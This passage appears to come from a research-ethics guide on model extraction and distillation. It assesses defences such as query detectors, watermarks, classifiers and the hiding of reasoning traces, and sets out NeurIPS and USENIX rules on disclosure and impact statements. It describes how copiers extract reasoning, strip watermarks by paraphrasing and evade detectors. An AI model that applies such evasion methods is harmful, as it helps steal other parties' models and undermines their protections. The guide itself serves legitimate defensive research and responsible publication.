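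If honest queries have an average similarity of 0.2 and the new batch is also honest, the result is 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0. If the new batch varies one template, its queries might have a similarity of 0.8 to each other but only 0.2 to honest ones, so the result is 0.8 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.6. The owner sets the alarm at a level that 95% of known honest batches stay below, so the detector will wrongly flag about one honest batch in 20.

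MMD and another detector, SEAT, recognised the attack that generates its own questions. They mostly failed to distinguish plain distillation from honest use, because the distillation questions came from ordinary conversations and published test sets. Both results are to be expected from detectors that use only the text of the queries. They can pick up differences in style, but a copier's queries may not differ in style, and the text doesn't show what the customer plans to do with the answers.

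A company can look at more than the text of each request. In February, Anthropic described classifiers that recognise attempts to collect a model's reasoning, and tools that look for coordination across many accounts. A request for careful data analysis seems innocent from one customer, but suspicious when hundreds of linked accounts send tens of thousands of variations. Anthropic also shares technical evidence with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, since a campaign may be easier to see when several companies combine what they know. But it acknowledges that new accounts replace the ones it bans.

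By October, Anthropic's classifiers had a false positive rate below 0.1%, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026). This is much lower than the benchmark's one in 20, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because the benchmark's detectors judge batches of queries. Even a low rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections if attacks are rare. If one request in 10,000 belonged to a campaign, a classifier that caught every such request but wrongly flagged 0.1% of honest ones would flag about ten honest requests for each malicious one. Customers can also be charged for legitimate requests that a classifier blocks, even though they get no answer.

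Detection and account checks also burden legitimate researchers. An academic who sends a service thousands of similar questions for an experiment will look a lot like a copier. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because people setting up fraudulent accounts had exploited those routes most often. A paper that recommends detection as a mitigation should include the burden on researchers among the drawbacks.

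### Marking the answers so that a copy can be recognised

An owner who can't prevent copying may still want to prove that it happened. The benchmark includes a defence called Radioactivity, which relies on a watermark (a statistical pattern in the text that readers don't notice). Before the model writes each token, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine a pseudorandom quarter of the vocabulary, called the green list. The service adds 2 to the score of every green token, which multiplies its odds relative to tokens outside the list by e², or about 7.4. If all tokens were otherwise equally likely, about 71% of the tokens in the answer would be green instead of 25%. The real figure is lower because the model is often almost certain of the next word.

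A copy that trains on this text may pick up a slight preference for green tokens. To test a suspect, the owner has it write something and counts them. In 1,000 tokens from an unrelated model, one would expect about 250 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 14. If the suspect writes 300, the chance of that happening by accident is roughly one in 8,000. (This assumes that each token is an independent draw, so a careful test has to deal with repeated phrases.)

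In practice, the copies often didn't pick up the preference. Liu and colleagues tested three defences that mark answers, and none left reliable evidence in copies made by different attacks. ADFP often left no signal at all. GINSEW worked best against the attack that generates its own questions. With Radioactivity, training on marked answers sometimes moved the detector's score in the wrong direction. The marks hardly affected the copies' abilities, as one would hope, but honest customers received watermarked text with little protection in return.

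The researchers also tried rewriting the marked answers in two ways before using them to train a copy. Both weakened the Radioactivity signal but also damaged the copy.

| Training data for the copy | Accuracy | Similarity to the target's answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers marked by Radioactivity | 58.1% | 0.377 |
| The same answers, rewritten by the first method | 56.1% | 0.173 |
| The same answers, rewritten by the second method | 48.6% | 0.088 |

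The similarity score compares the meaning of the two models' texts and is adjusted so that unrelated texts score around zero. A copier who removes the mark gets a less faithful copy, and with the second method also a much less capable one. This benefits the owner, but only if the copy inherited the mark. For ADFP there was no signal to remove, so the low score after rewriting doesn't show whether the rewriting worked.

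The benchmark's tenth defence, DuFFin, measures how often a suspect model's answers to 508 test questions agree with the target's, without marking anything. Copies made by plain distillation didn't consistently agree with the target more often than unrelated models did. An owner who relied on such a test might accuse the wrong company, a serious mistake if the accusation led to a lawsuit or export restrictions. Researchers who propose a way of recognising copies should therefore report how often it flags models that aren't copies, including models from the same family as the target.

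### Restricting access to the reasoning

The strongest reported results from commercial services come from hiding reasoning traces from customers. Claude's reasoning leaves Anthropic's servers only in encrypted form. In a long conversation, the customer's software sends the encrypted reasoning back with each new message so that the model can build on its earlier thinking. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, explains that copiers had found ways to misuse this arrangement to make the model print its reasoning.

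Anthropic now ties each reasoning block to the conversation that produced it. When a block comes back, the service checks that the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the list of tools and all the earlier messages are unchanged before letting the model use its earlier reasoning. If anything has changed, the service returns an error, unless the developer has chosen to have the model answer without the block. On several of Anthropic's models, blocks also work only in the account that created them or a linked one, so a copier can't simply move collected conversations to a new account after a ban.

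Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. This is another version of the 90% to 99% cut in harvested data that the company reported in October, and the range is the same. A copier who gets fewer reasoning tokens may still collect just as many final answers. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects, so the figure would improve without real progress if some copiers became better at hiding. The company describes the evidence as early.

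Anthropic also measured how much reasoning traces help someone copy a model. Copies trained on full traces scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real faults in existing software, while those trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%, failing about 44% more tasks. This is good evidence that hiding the full traces helps, but a model that scores 71.8% is still useful for programming. Measuring how much the summaries improved the copies would require the starting model's score.

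This result seems to conflict with Jiang's finding that removing reasoning traces had no effect on a copy's programming ability, but the two tests are very different. Jiang's involves writing one short function at a time, and the function itself shows how to solve the problem. Fixing a fault in a large program requires finding it first, and the finished repair doesn't show how it was found. Reasoning traces are probably more useful to a copier when a task has many steps that the answer doesn't show.

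OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on November 20, describes a similar combination of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. Its main result comes from an internal test, in which attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra (summarised in O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). OpenAI also found that student models learned more about programming and defensive security from exact traces than from high-level summaries.

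A success rate of 0.2% is impressively low, but a copier can try many times. At that rate, about 24 of the more than 12,000 techniques that the laboratory tried on Claude would have worked. OpenAI's test used its own collection of attacks, so the rate for new ones could be higher. The test does support the claim that the newer model resists the attacks OpenAI knows about far better than the older one does.

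### Whether hiding the reasoning is enough

Javaheri and colleagues are more pessimistic. They found that copies made with simple attacks did as well after reinforcement learning as copies trained on the full hidden traces, so they conclude that a defence probably won't work if it reveals enough to reconstruct the reasoning even approximately. A good summary might well reveal that much, since it is meant to tell the customer roughly how the model reached its answer.

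OpenAI's comparison offers some evidence against this, because its students also went through reinforcement learning and those with exact traces still did better. But that training was light, according to O'Shei. A copier with enough computing power could train for much longer, and the advantage of exact traces might then shrink or disappear. The disagreement is therefore about how much further training copiers can do, and an experiment that varied the amount would help to resolve it. For now, researchers can claim that hiding traces makes copying more expensive, but not that it prevents copying. Javaheri and colleagues think that defences acting on whole batches of answers could work better than those acting on each answer separately.

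The restriction also causes problems for honest developers. Many programs shorten a long conversation by summarising its earlier turns, insert reminders or change the available tools halfway through. Any of these can now cause an error, and Anthropic says developers may need to adjust their software. Dropping the affected reasoning blocks avoids the error, but the model may then write significantly more tokens, which the customer pays for. Anthropic's developer documentation, also titled *Preserved thinking*, says that a developer who removes a password or personal data from a conversation must also remove every reasoning block after the point where the password or data first appeared. Leaving conversations unchanged has a small benefit, because the service can reuse earlier computation, which makes it cheaper and faster.

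To limit the disruption, Anthropic began with new accounts, where it saw the most abuse. The check covers everyone on Anthropic's two newest models, but on several others it still covers only accounts created since August 31, 2026. The claim that "Anthropic blocks this technique" is therefore too broad.

O'Shei objects to hiding reasoning at all. Customers pay for the reasoning tokens, and reasoning is often the first sign that an automated system has stopped following its instructions. A customer who can't read it may notice only after the system has deleted something important. O'Shei accepts that the reasoning isn't always a reliable account of what a model is doing, but hiding it still creates a safety risk, even though companies present it as a safety benefit. An author who recommends hiding reasoning should mention both the risk and the claimed benefit.

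### Choosing a claim that the evidence supports

Authors who propose a defence should test it against several attacks, including one by a copier who knows about the defence. They should then train the copy further and measure it again. They should report the starting model's score and the effect on honest customers in the same table as the effect on the copy. Authors who cite someone else's defence can usually make only a narrow claim about it. The last column of this table gives wording that the evidence supports as of early December 2026.

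| Defence | What it protects | Evidence | Cost to honest users | Claim the evidence allows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paraphrasing answers | Very little in tests so far | Jiang found no consistent loss to the copy at three strengths | Up to 12% lower programming scores | "Paraphrasing did not stop simple distillation between two related models." |
| Giving some wrong answers | The target's conversational quality, slightly | With 30% wrong answers, Jiang's copy lost 7% on conversation and 2% on maths | Almost a quarter of the maths score | "Deliberate errors harmed users more than the copy in a maths test." |
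| Antidistillation sampling | Reasoning shown in the answers | About a 40% loss to a copy trained on unprocessed answers; Libon and colleagues and Liu and colleagues found it much weaker in other conditions | About 20% of the target's accuracy for that loss | "It reduces what some copiers learn, but not those who process the answers first." |
| Detecting unusual queries | The service, against attacks with a distinctive style | Liu and colleagues' detectors recognised generated questions but mostly missed plain distillation | False alarms for about 5% of honest batches | "Detectors can recognise some extraction attacks from their queries." |
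| Classifiers and account checks | The service, against coordinated campaigns | Anthropic reports under 0.1% false positives | Blocked requests that customers may still pay for; extra checks on researchers | "One company reports few false alarms." |
| Watermarks that a copy inherits | The owner's ability to prove copying | Signals survived only some of Liu and colleagues' attacks | Possible false accusations | "A watermark may provide evidence of copying, but its absence proves nothing." |
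| Hiding reasoning and tying it to a conversation | Full reasoning traces | Anthropic reports 90% to 99% less harvested data, and 71.8% for copies trained on summaries against 80.4% on full traces; OpenAI reports a fall in successful attacks from 54.0% to 0.2% | Changes to software, extra tokens and less insight into what the model is doing | "This makes full traces much harder to collect, but copies can still learn from summaries and answers." |
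| Limiting probabilities and score adjustments | A language model's last layer | Carlini and colleagues estimate that the fixes made their attack about ten times as expensive | Fewer features for customers | "The fixes raise the cost of the known attack without ruling it out." |

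## Finding out what the conference requires

Authors who know what their attack can do and which defences they can honestly recommend must still present this in the form a conference expects. Requirements differ between conferences and change often. In 2026, USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, could reject a paper for lacking an ethics appendix, but for 2027 it only recommends one. NeurIPS has never had such an appendix, but its reviewers can send a paper to separate ethics reviewers, as they did with Chen and colleagues' theorem in 2021.

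### How the NeurIPS rules developed

In 2020, NeurIPS asked authors for a section on the broader impact of their work and opened a separate review track for papers that raised ethical concerns, but authors had no public guidelines on what might count as a concern. Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2021), who drafted the first guidelines, describe the 2020 effort in *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines* as an experiment that helped them refine their criteria.

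From 2021, NeurIPS required every submission to include a checklist on reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and effects on society. Chen and colleagues were therefore among the first researchers who could look up the standards that ethics reviewers would apply to their work. In 2023, NeurIPS added a Code of Ethics as a minimum standard for all papers.

The checklist is still compulsory. In its handbook, NeurIPS (2026) tells authors that they don't need a "broader impacts" section but should consider possible harms, which they may discuss anywhere in the paper. A discussion in the main text counts toward the nine-page limit, but the checklist doesn't. NeurIPS also tells reviewers to reward authors for being open about potential harms, so an honest paragraph about misuse should help a paper.

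### How a paper reaches ethics review in 2026

A paper goes to ethics review if an ordinary reviewer or the area chair flags it. (An area chair supervises the reviews of a group of papers and recommends decisions.) The review form lists major concerns to choose from. "Safety and security" fits most extraction papers, and "data privacy, copyright, and consent" fits those that may expose training data. NeurIPS reserves flags for concerns that would justify rejection if valid, and it asks reviewers not to lower a paper's score for the same concern before the ethics review.

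Reviewers should request an ethics review only when they need an expert's opinion. If the problem is already clear, they should take it to the area chair. NeurIPS gives one example of a clear problem as a paper that fails to discuss the dual-use implications of its method, meaning how people could use it for harm as well as for good. The area chair can ask for a revision or reject the paper and encourage the authors to submit it elsewhere. The area chair could therefore reject an extraction paper that never mentions misuse without any ethics reviewer reading it.

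NeurIPS ethics reviewers each took up to five papers in 2026, mostly between July 6 and July 20. The conference asks them whether the flagged concerns are valid, whether the other reviewers missed any, and whether the authors' mitigations are sufficient. They may recommend further mitigations or conclude that there is no ethical problem. The authors see the ethics reviewers' comments and can reply.

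Ethics reviewers can't reject a paper, but the ordinary reviewers and the area chair take their comments into account. In extreme cases, the program chairs, who run the selection of papers, can reject a paper on ethical grounds whatever its scientific quality. In 2023, NeurIPS left such rejections to the area chairs. NeurIPS writes in its 2026 call for ethics reviewers that when papers were rejected on ethical grounds in the past, their authors received substantial guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit.

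NeurIPS doesn't publicly label the papers that reviewers flag, and authors can choose whether to publish the ethics review of an accepted paper. But it does publish the ordinary reviews of every accepted paper, along with the authors' replies, so authors who have left a dangerous detail out of their paper should be careful not to explain it in a reply to an ordinary reviewer. Reviews of rejected papers stay private unless the authors ask to make them public.

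### What NeurIPS expects from a paper about an attack

NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) contains the sentence that best fits model extraction. It warns that a new adversarial attack "might give unbalanced power to malicious entities", and that authors should then provide defences and other mitigations, as is standard in computer security. The sentence probably dates from the first version of the guidelines, since a journal that adapted them and credits the 2021 committee has the same wording.

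Machine learning researchers often use "adversarial attack" to mean an input that fools a model, but the reasoning applies equally to extraction. The important word, "unbalanced", applies less to Chen and colleagues' theorem or the last-layer attack than to a much better way of distilling language models, which owners could slow down but not stop. Authors are therefore under the most pressure to offer a defence for the attacks that are hardest to defend against.

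NeurIPS makes this easier by telling ethics reviewers that a paper "does not need to completely resolve the ethical risk". Authors can recommend a partial defence and report how much it burdens honest users. They can also count their own precautions, such as warning an owner early or withholding the copied model. Chen and colleagues' suggestions for future safeguards were reasonable for a theorem with little immediate use to attackers, but they would be inadequate for an attack that already works on commercial services.

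NeurIPS also acknowledges that harm often comes from the combined progress of many papers, which makes it hard to attribute the harm to any one of them. The papers on extracting ReLU networks are a good example, but the guidelines contain no method for judging such a series.

### When disclosure and reproducibility conflict

In its Code of Ethics, NeurIPS tells authors who expose a vulnerability to follow the system owner's responsible disclosure procedures. It also expects them to provide enough information for others to reproduce their results, and stresses access to details such as code and model weights so that outsiders can examine the work.

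These duties conflict when a paper describes an attack on a commercial model. Code released before the owner fixes the flaw can be used to attack the model, and code released afterwards no longer reproduces the result. A theorem doesn't create this conflict, because anyone can check the proof.

NeurIPS doesn't rank the two duties, but its rules on sharing code are fairly flexible. Under the version of the code of ethics in the 2026 handbook, a description of the software counts as one form of reproducibility information. NeurIPS encourages authors to submit code but doesn't require it, and reviewers must keep any code they receive confidential. An author could therefore show reviewers the full attack, publish a version that runs only on open models and describe the rest in words.

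The disclosure rule also gives owners a lot of power. If a company's procedure forbids researchers to publish without its consent, following it could mean never publishing. NeurIPS sets no time limit, so authors would have to argue that they had waited long enough, for example by citing the customary 90 days.

Another NeurIPS rule may alarm extraction researchers more. It prohibits circulating research that "builds upon or facilitates illegal activity". Read literally, this could exclude much of the research on attacks, but NeurIPS evidently accepts papers about new attacks, since it explains what it expects from them. A reviewer therefore shouldn't reject an extraction paper on this rule alone. The words "builds upon" are more concerning if the authors broke the law to get their results. NeurIPS can investigate even after publication, and its penalties include revoking a paper's published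 status and informing the authors' universities.

### What USENIX Security required in 2026

USENIX, which runs the USENIX Security conference, lists model stealing among the attacks it wants papers about. Authors have to state who the attacker is and how general and practical the attack is. The 2026 rules were stricter than NeurIPS's in several ways.

| | NeurIPS 2026 | USENIX Security 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
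| Where authors discuss ethics | Anywhere in the paper, and in the checklist | In a separate appendix of up to one page |
| Who gets an ethics assessment | Papers that reviewers or area chairs flag | Every paper |
| When to tell an owner about a flaw | According to the owner's procedure | As soon as the authors find it, unless they have convincing reasons to wait |
| Code and data | Encouraged | Required at submission, unless the authors explain why they can't share them |

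The ethics appendix had to contain a stakeholder-based analysis or justify a different approach. A stakeholder is anyone who can affect the research or be affected by it. Authors had to identify the stakeholders, explain how the research and its publication could affect each of them, and describe which harms they had reduced and which remained. They then had to justify doing the research and, separately, publishing it.

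Suppose a university team wants to copy a commercial embedding model by training on its answers. The company pays for the computing and may lose customers if the copy spreads. Its other customers could get slower service during the experiment, and people whose writing is in the training data could lose some privacy. The team may face a legal claim, which matters most to a student who didn't feel free to refuse the work. A stakeholder list based on *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (Davis, Chen and colleagues, 2025) would also include adversaries who might misuse the results and researchers who might build on them. The team might reasonably decide to run a small experiment and publish its measurements, but not the copied model.

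USENIX has specific rules for experiments on live services, including services that give access to models whose internals are secret. Authors must consider the cost to the provider and the effect on its users. They should look for safer methods, even difficult ones, and explain why the experiment was necessary. They can't justify it simply by citing earlier researchers who did the same.

If an experiment breaks a service's terms, the authors must at least have weighed the risks and concluded that the experiment was appropriate. They may leave some or all of their reasoning out of the paper. In 2025, USENIX wanted the justification in the paper, which could have meant publishing an admission that a company's lawyers might use. The newer rule protects researchers better but can leave reviewers with less of the reasoning to assess.

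### What authors may withhold

Authors also had to include an Open Science appendix listing every artifact needed to evaluate the paper and how reviewers could get it. USENIX let authors withhold artifacts they couldn't share if they explained why in the appendix. Its examples of acceptable reasons were licensing restrictions, the need to prevent harm connected with study subjects, and the need "to prevent adversarial methods from being used adversarially before defenses are deployed".

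The last reason would have allowed Carlini and colleagues to withhold their attack code in the months before OpenAI and Google changed their services, but it stops applying once defences are in place. It fits distillation less well, because a complete defence may never exist. The three reasons are only examples, so authors could still argue that releasing a large collection of a model's answers would help copiers indefinitely, but they would have to make that case themselves.

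Sharing code only with reviewers was also risky, because USENIX accepted papers on the condition that anything authors provided at submission remained publicly available. Authors who wanted to show reviewers an attack without publishing it needed to ask the program chairs first.

The committee that checks artifacts gives harsher instructions. In USENIX Security's *Ethics and open science policy*, it threatens to reject papers immediately, even after conditional acceptance, if authors don't share their artifacts publicly and permanently, and it mentions no exceptions. However, USENIX still told authors with accepted papers to explain why any artifacts would remain unavailable, so the exception did apply to final papers. Authors who rely on it would be wise to get the chairs' agreement in writing.

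Authors could also ask USENIX to hold the paper itself until the conference opened on August 12, 2026. USENIX normally published papers from the first round of submissions soon after their final versions were due that January, so the delay could give a model's owner nearly seven more months to fix a flaw.

For 2027, USENIX still requires the Open Science appendix but only recommends one on ethics. An author preparing a paper for the round that ends in May 2027 could therefore omit the stakeholder analysis, but this would be unwise for an extraction paper because reviewers are likely to have the same questions either way.

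### TMLR and ACM CCS

The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) adapted its rules from those of NeurIPS and kept the sentence about unbalanced power. Its ordinary reviewers assess concerns about broader impact, mainly to help authors improve the paper, but in rare cases the journal can reject a paper that violates key ethical principles. TMLR also tells authors to avoid "excessive speculation", which is good advice for a theorist who wants to discuss the theft of a commercial chatbot but has a proof only for networks with one hidden layer.

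ACM CCS, another leading security conference, had appendices on open science and ethics in its 2026 template and followed USENIX's 2026 ethics policy. It tells authors that approval from a university ethics board may not be enough, though it isn't strictly necessary.

A University of Minnesota team submitted deliberately flawed changes to the Linux operating system without its developers' consent. As Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) recount in *Ethics in Computer Security Research*, peer reviewers advised the team to consult its university's review board, which decided that the work didn't involve human subjects. The team's paper was accepted, then withdrawn after a public controversy. A board might easily reach the same decision about model extraction, because the researchers only query a computer.

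### How well the rules work

Sri Ramulu and colleagues read all 1,154 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2024, the year before USENIX made ethics sections compulsory. They found no discussion of ethics in 839 (73%). Many of these papers contained proofs or new system designs and reported no specific vulnerability, so the omission wasn't always a failing.

| Type of paper | Number | Discussed ethics |
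| --- | --- | --- |
| Studies involving human subjects | 116 | 88% |
| All other papers | 1,038 | 21% |

Most extraction papers belong in the second row. Technical papers that discussed ethics mostly focused on telling owners about vulnerabilities, which 257 papers in the whole sample mentioned. Only 159 weighed risks against benefits or described reducing the risks. Without a rule, then, researchers publishing an extraction attack might describe whom they warned but not whether publication would do more harm than good.

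The team also interviewed 24 researchers, who often relied on instinct and experience to make ethical decisions. One pointed out that reviewers can't determine whether research was ethical, only whether the authors addressed the issues in writing. For instance, a reviewer of an extraction paper can't see whether its authors used false accounts. Conferences therefore have good reason to ask for facts that someone could check later, as USENIX does when it tells authors to name the parties they warned and report the outcome.

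*Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026) analyses 99 calls for papers and 37 review forms from the same four conferences, and draws on interviews with 20 researchers, half of them senior. When USENIX made ethics sections compulsory in 2025, it rejected more than 20% of submissions in the first round, mainly for lacking one. This must refer to rejections on formal grounds, since these conferences eventually turn down most submissions. The figure shows that many authors hadn't read the new rules, not that their research was unethical.

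More than half of the interviewees said that ethics sections had helped them reflect on their work. But people who agree to an interview about ethics probably care about it more than most, and neither study measured whether the rules had prevented any harm. There is therefore moderate evidence that compulsory ethics sections make authors reflect, and almost no evidence that they make research safer.

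### Objections to the rules

Many researchers complain that compulsory sections produce empty text. Two junior researchers interviewed by Hantke and colleagues admitted to copying their ethics sections from other papers or having a language model write them. A senior interviewee compared strict enforcement to complicated password rules, which lead people to reuse weak passwords. Others replied that a section takes little effort and that the papers with the worst problems come from authors who don't realise that ethics applies to them. This reply is persuasive for extraction research, where a theorist may sincerely believe that a proof can't hurt anyone. As a compromise, Hantke and colleagues suggest that every author answer four short questions about stakeholders, impacts, mitigations and the decision to proceed, and that authors whose work raises no concerns be allowed to skip the full discussion.

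Another objection is that review comes too late, after researchers have done their experiments. This is less of a problem for extraction than for experiments on people, because much of the harm would come from publication. But NeurIPS and USENIX both let authors post a paper online while it is under review, so reviewers may be debating whether to publish a method that anyone can already download. Several interviewees wanted advice before starting a project. Two senior interviewees said a service offering this once existed but closed because few people used it.

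Standards also differ between conferences. One interviewee had seen a leading conference reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it. A single ethics board for all four conferences could prevent this, and the interviewees rated the idea 4 out of 5 on average. However, Hantke and colleagues had told them to ignore feasibility, and several still doubted that the conferences could share staff and money. A shared set of written policies would be easier to achieve, and the researchers have started a public wiki to develop one.

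Even consistent rejection might not keep a harmful paper from readers, since its authors can publish it elsewhere. Two interviewees dismissed this worry, saying that such papers have "basically no impact" and do little for a researcher's career. That may discourage academics from doing unethical work, but it is a weak answer for extraction attacks, because someone who wants to copy a model doesn't care how prestigious the venue was.

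Finally, some interviewees doubted that the benefits justify the work, because few submissions have raised serious concerns. USENIX's policy change for 2027 may provide some evidence. Hantke and colleagues found ethics-related terms in 28.3% of USENIX Security papers from 2024, when authors could choose whether to discuss ethics. If the share in 2027 is much higher, two years of compulsory sections will probably have changed what authors do voluntarily.

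## Writing the impact statement and answering ethics reviewers

Chen and colleagues' exchange with their ethics reviewers in 2021 led to a published paragraph of about 150 words. Other authors can learn from the case by comparing what the researchers promised during review with what they later published.

### What Chen and colleagues promised and what they published

Liu and colleagues, who studied that year's ethics reviews, quote from the reply. Chen, Klivans and Meka are "in complete agreement" that the dangers of designing extraction algorithms are very real, and they promise to "incorporate elements of this discussion" in the final version and to "formulate new directions towards mitigating such attacks". They could only promise changes at that stage because NeurIPS did not accept revised papers during review in 2021 (*Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer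 Review*, 2026).

Chen and colleagues put the paragraph at the end of their introduction, under the heading "Limitations and Societal Impact".

| | Reply to the ethics reviewers | Published paragraph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The danger | "Very real" | This line of work "does pose a risk" |
| The harms | Not in the parts that Liu and colleagues quote | Theft of proprietary models, leakage of sensitive training data, and adversarial examples |
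| The safeguards | "New directions" for mitigation | Noise in the answers, if someone can prove that it makes learning hard; query limits based on lower bounds |
| Who has to act | The authors, who will formulate the directions | Unnamed researchers who would prove the results, and companies that would apply them |

Chen and colleagues kept their promise as worded, which was easy because any two suggestions would count as "new directions".

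The paragraph is weaker on this particular theorem. Chen and colleagues attribute the risk to a whole line of work, so a reader can't tell how much of the danger is new. They also warn that attackers could misuse "the extracted parameters", although they explain in the same introduction that nobody can recover all the weights of an arbitrary network with a bounded number of queries. The warning is fair for the field, since other papers do recover parameters, but it overstates what this algorithm does.

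The two safeguards come without any limits, although researchers had shown by 2018 that an attacker can average out simple noise.

Liu and colleagues don't compare the submission with the final paper, so it isn't certain which sentences the ethics review prompted. The paragraph is unchanged in a longer version dated November 9, *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (Chen, Klivans and Meka, 2021). The following year, however, the three researchers did pursue the subject themselves, proving with a colleague that some deeper networks are hard to extract.

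### How other authors and ethics reviewers handled the task

Liu and colleagues found impact statements in about a third of the papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2021. Those in the main text had a median length of 113 words. The researchers then closely read a random sample of 231 statements.

| What the authors did | Share of 231 statements |
| --- | --- |
| Discussed positive effects | 36% |
| Warned against particular uses or settings | 18% |
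| Named malicious users as a source of harm | 14% |
| Proposed a mitigation | 11% |
| Said that theoretical work has no effect on society | 7.8% |
| Carried out a mitigation | 2.2% |
| Claimed that benefits outweigh harms | 1% |

Chen and colleagues proposed safeguards, which most authors did not do. But even minimal statements counted as proposals. One team wrote only that people should make sure nobody uses its method for any purpose with negative social effects.

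The ethics reviewers also mostly asked for more discussion. Liu and colleagues read 96 ethics reviews of 50 papers. In 51% of the reviews, the reviewer asked the authors to identify or discuss an issue, and in 27.1% the reviewer recommended mitigation. Reviewers recommended adding material in two thirds of the reviews and removing some in 6.3%. One reviewer of a paper on a privacy attack wrote that the authors should ideally have published a defence with the attack, or at least discussed existing protections more fully. This standard is also sensible for extraction papers.

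Authors replied to 56 of the 96 reviews. When a reviewer had made suggestions, the authors who replied were always willing to adopt at least some of them. Many also justified their work. The last column of this table gives an invented example of each justification, written for an extraction paper.

| Justification | Share of 56 reviews with replies | Invented example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Describing benefits | 26.8% | "Owners can use our attack to test their own services." |
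| Limiting the scope | 21.4% | "The attack works only if the service returns exact scores." |
| Correcting the reviewer | 19.6% | "We recover one layer, not the whole model." |
| Citing other work | 10.7% | "An earlier attack needs only labels." |

Any of these can be a good argument or an evasion. One team that Liu and colleagues quote limited the scope of its work by saying it didn't want anyone to use its model in production. An attacker can ignore that wish, but not a mathematical condition such as the need for exact scores.

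These replies are probably more cooperative than average. The reviews of 215 rejected papers are not public, so most of the evidence comes from authors whose papers NeurIPS accepted. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that authors answered 31% of all 452 ethics reviews, compared with 58% of the public ones. Some authors had already withdrawn their papers.

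### Writing the statement

Authors can't rely on conference rules when deciding what to cover. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, compare the 2026 rules of six security conferences, none of which requires every paper to discuss misuse.

Liu and colleagues recommend starting an impact statement with issues specific to the paper before moving on to those of the whole field. Authors who claim that benefits outweigh harms should give reasons and, if possible, evidence. Impact statements often lack evidence. Albert and colleagues read 88 statements from NeurIPS 2020 and found that only 28 cited other work.

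Liu and colleagues also suggest considering harm caused by people who mean well. With an extraction paper, for example, an auditor might use the method to copy a lender's model for a good reason and then store the copy carelessly.

The following invented paragraph is an example of a more specific impact statement for Chen and colleagues' theorem. It is only slightly longer than the real one.

> Our theorem means that keeping the weights of a network with one hidden layer secret does not, in principle, protect it from someone who can choose inputs and see exact outputs. The most direct harm would be to the owner, who could lose customers to a copy. The copy has a small average error on Gaussian inputs but need not have the original's weights. We have not measured how many queries a real network would take, and our guarantee does not cover deeper networks or services that return only labels.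 Faster attacks on ordinary small networks are already public. We add a guarantee for unusual networks, including any designed to defeat those attacks, so owners should not rely on such designs. We looked for a commercial service that meets our assumptions and found none, so we have not notified anyone. Adding fresh noise to each answer is not a complete defence, because an attacker can repeat a query and average the results. Whether another kind of noise could make extraction provably hard is an open problem.

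The authors would have had to search for a vulnerable service before writing that sentence, which is one reason to draft the statement early. The paragraph leaves out harms involving adversarial examples and training data because the theorem contributes to them too indirectly to justify the space. A reviewer might reasonably ask for a sentence on them.

Authors who attacked a real service also need to report how they did it and whom they told. The statement can be very short. Tramèr and colleagues used two sentences in a footnote to say that they had trained the target models in their own accounts and had informed the affected services in February 2016.

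The discussion of ethical issues is harder to miss if it is all in one section with a clear title. Bengio and colleagues didn't require ethics reviewers to read whole papers, but without doing so, reviewers found it difficult to judge whether authors had dealt with a problem. In about 35% of the papers with two ethics reviews, only one reviewer thought that the authors had acknowledged the issue.

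### What a reply should contain

A reply to an ethics reviewer needs five things, usually in this order:

1. A concession of whatever is true in the concern, in specific terms.
2. The risk that the paper adds to what attackers can already do.
3. A mitigation, with the evidence for it and its limits.
4. The people who have to act for the mitigation to work, and whether they know.
5. The changes to the paper, with the new wording where possible.

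The concession should come first because it makes clear what the two sides disagree about. A reviewer can use a specific concession, such as "Our attack recovers the last layer of any model whose service offers these two features." If the statement says only that "the dangers are very real," a reviewer can't tell which dangers the authors mean or how serious they think each one is.

Authors should compare the added risk with a baseline, such as the cost of the best earlier attack on the same target. If they haven't made that comparison, they should say so and explain what they would expect it to show. Describing only the total danger of model extraction makes the paper look worse than it is, and a reply that covers only the paper's scientific novelty doesn't address the concern.

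Authors shouldn't claim more for a mitigation than its tests support. If they know of no defence that works, they should say so. They and the reviewers can then discuss whether to withhold part of the work or delay publication, which is more useful than arguing about a weak defence.

Impact statements most often leave out who has to act. Liu and colleagues found that authors who passed responsibility to the people applying their methods often asked for "caution" or "care" and gave little further guidance. Other authors left the problem to their whole subfield or to future work. The owner of a language model can't do much with advice to be careful about what the service returns. It is more useful to recommend a specific change, such as stopping customers from combining probabilities with adjustments to token scores.

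If the conference doesn't accept a revised file during review, authors can still revise the paper and paste the new sentences into their reply, so the reviewer can judge the text instead of a description of it.

### An invented comment and two replies

Suppose a team has found a better way to choose the questions used to distill a language model. In its tests on an open model, a copy trained on 4,000 answers to questions chosen this way did as well as one trained on 10,000 answers to random questions. The team also has 50,000 answers from a commercial model and plans to release them with its code. The example is invented, including the figures, the comment and both replies.

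An ethics reviewer writes:

> This method would make it cheaper to copy commercial language models. The authors offer no defence, and their impact statement says only that the method "could be misused". They also plan to release 50,000 answers from a commercial model, which would let anyone start copying it.

A weak reply might be:

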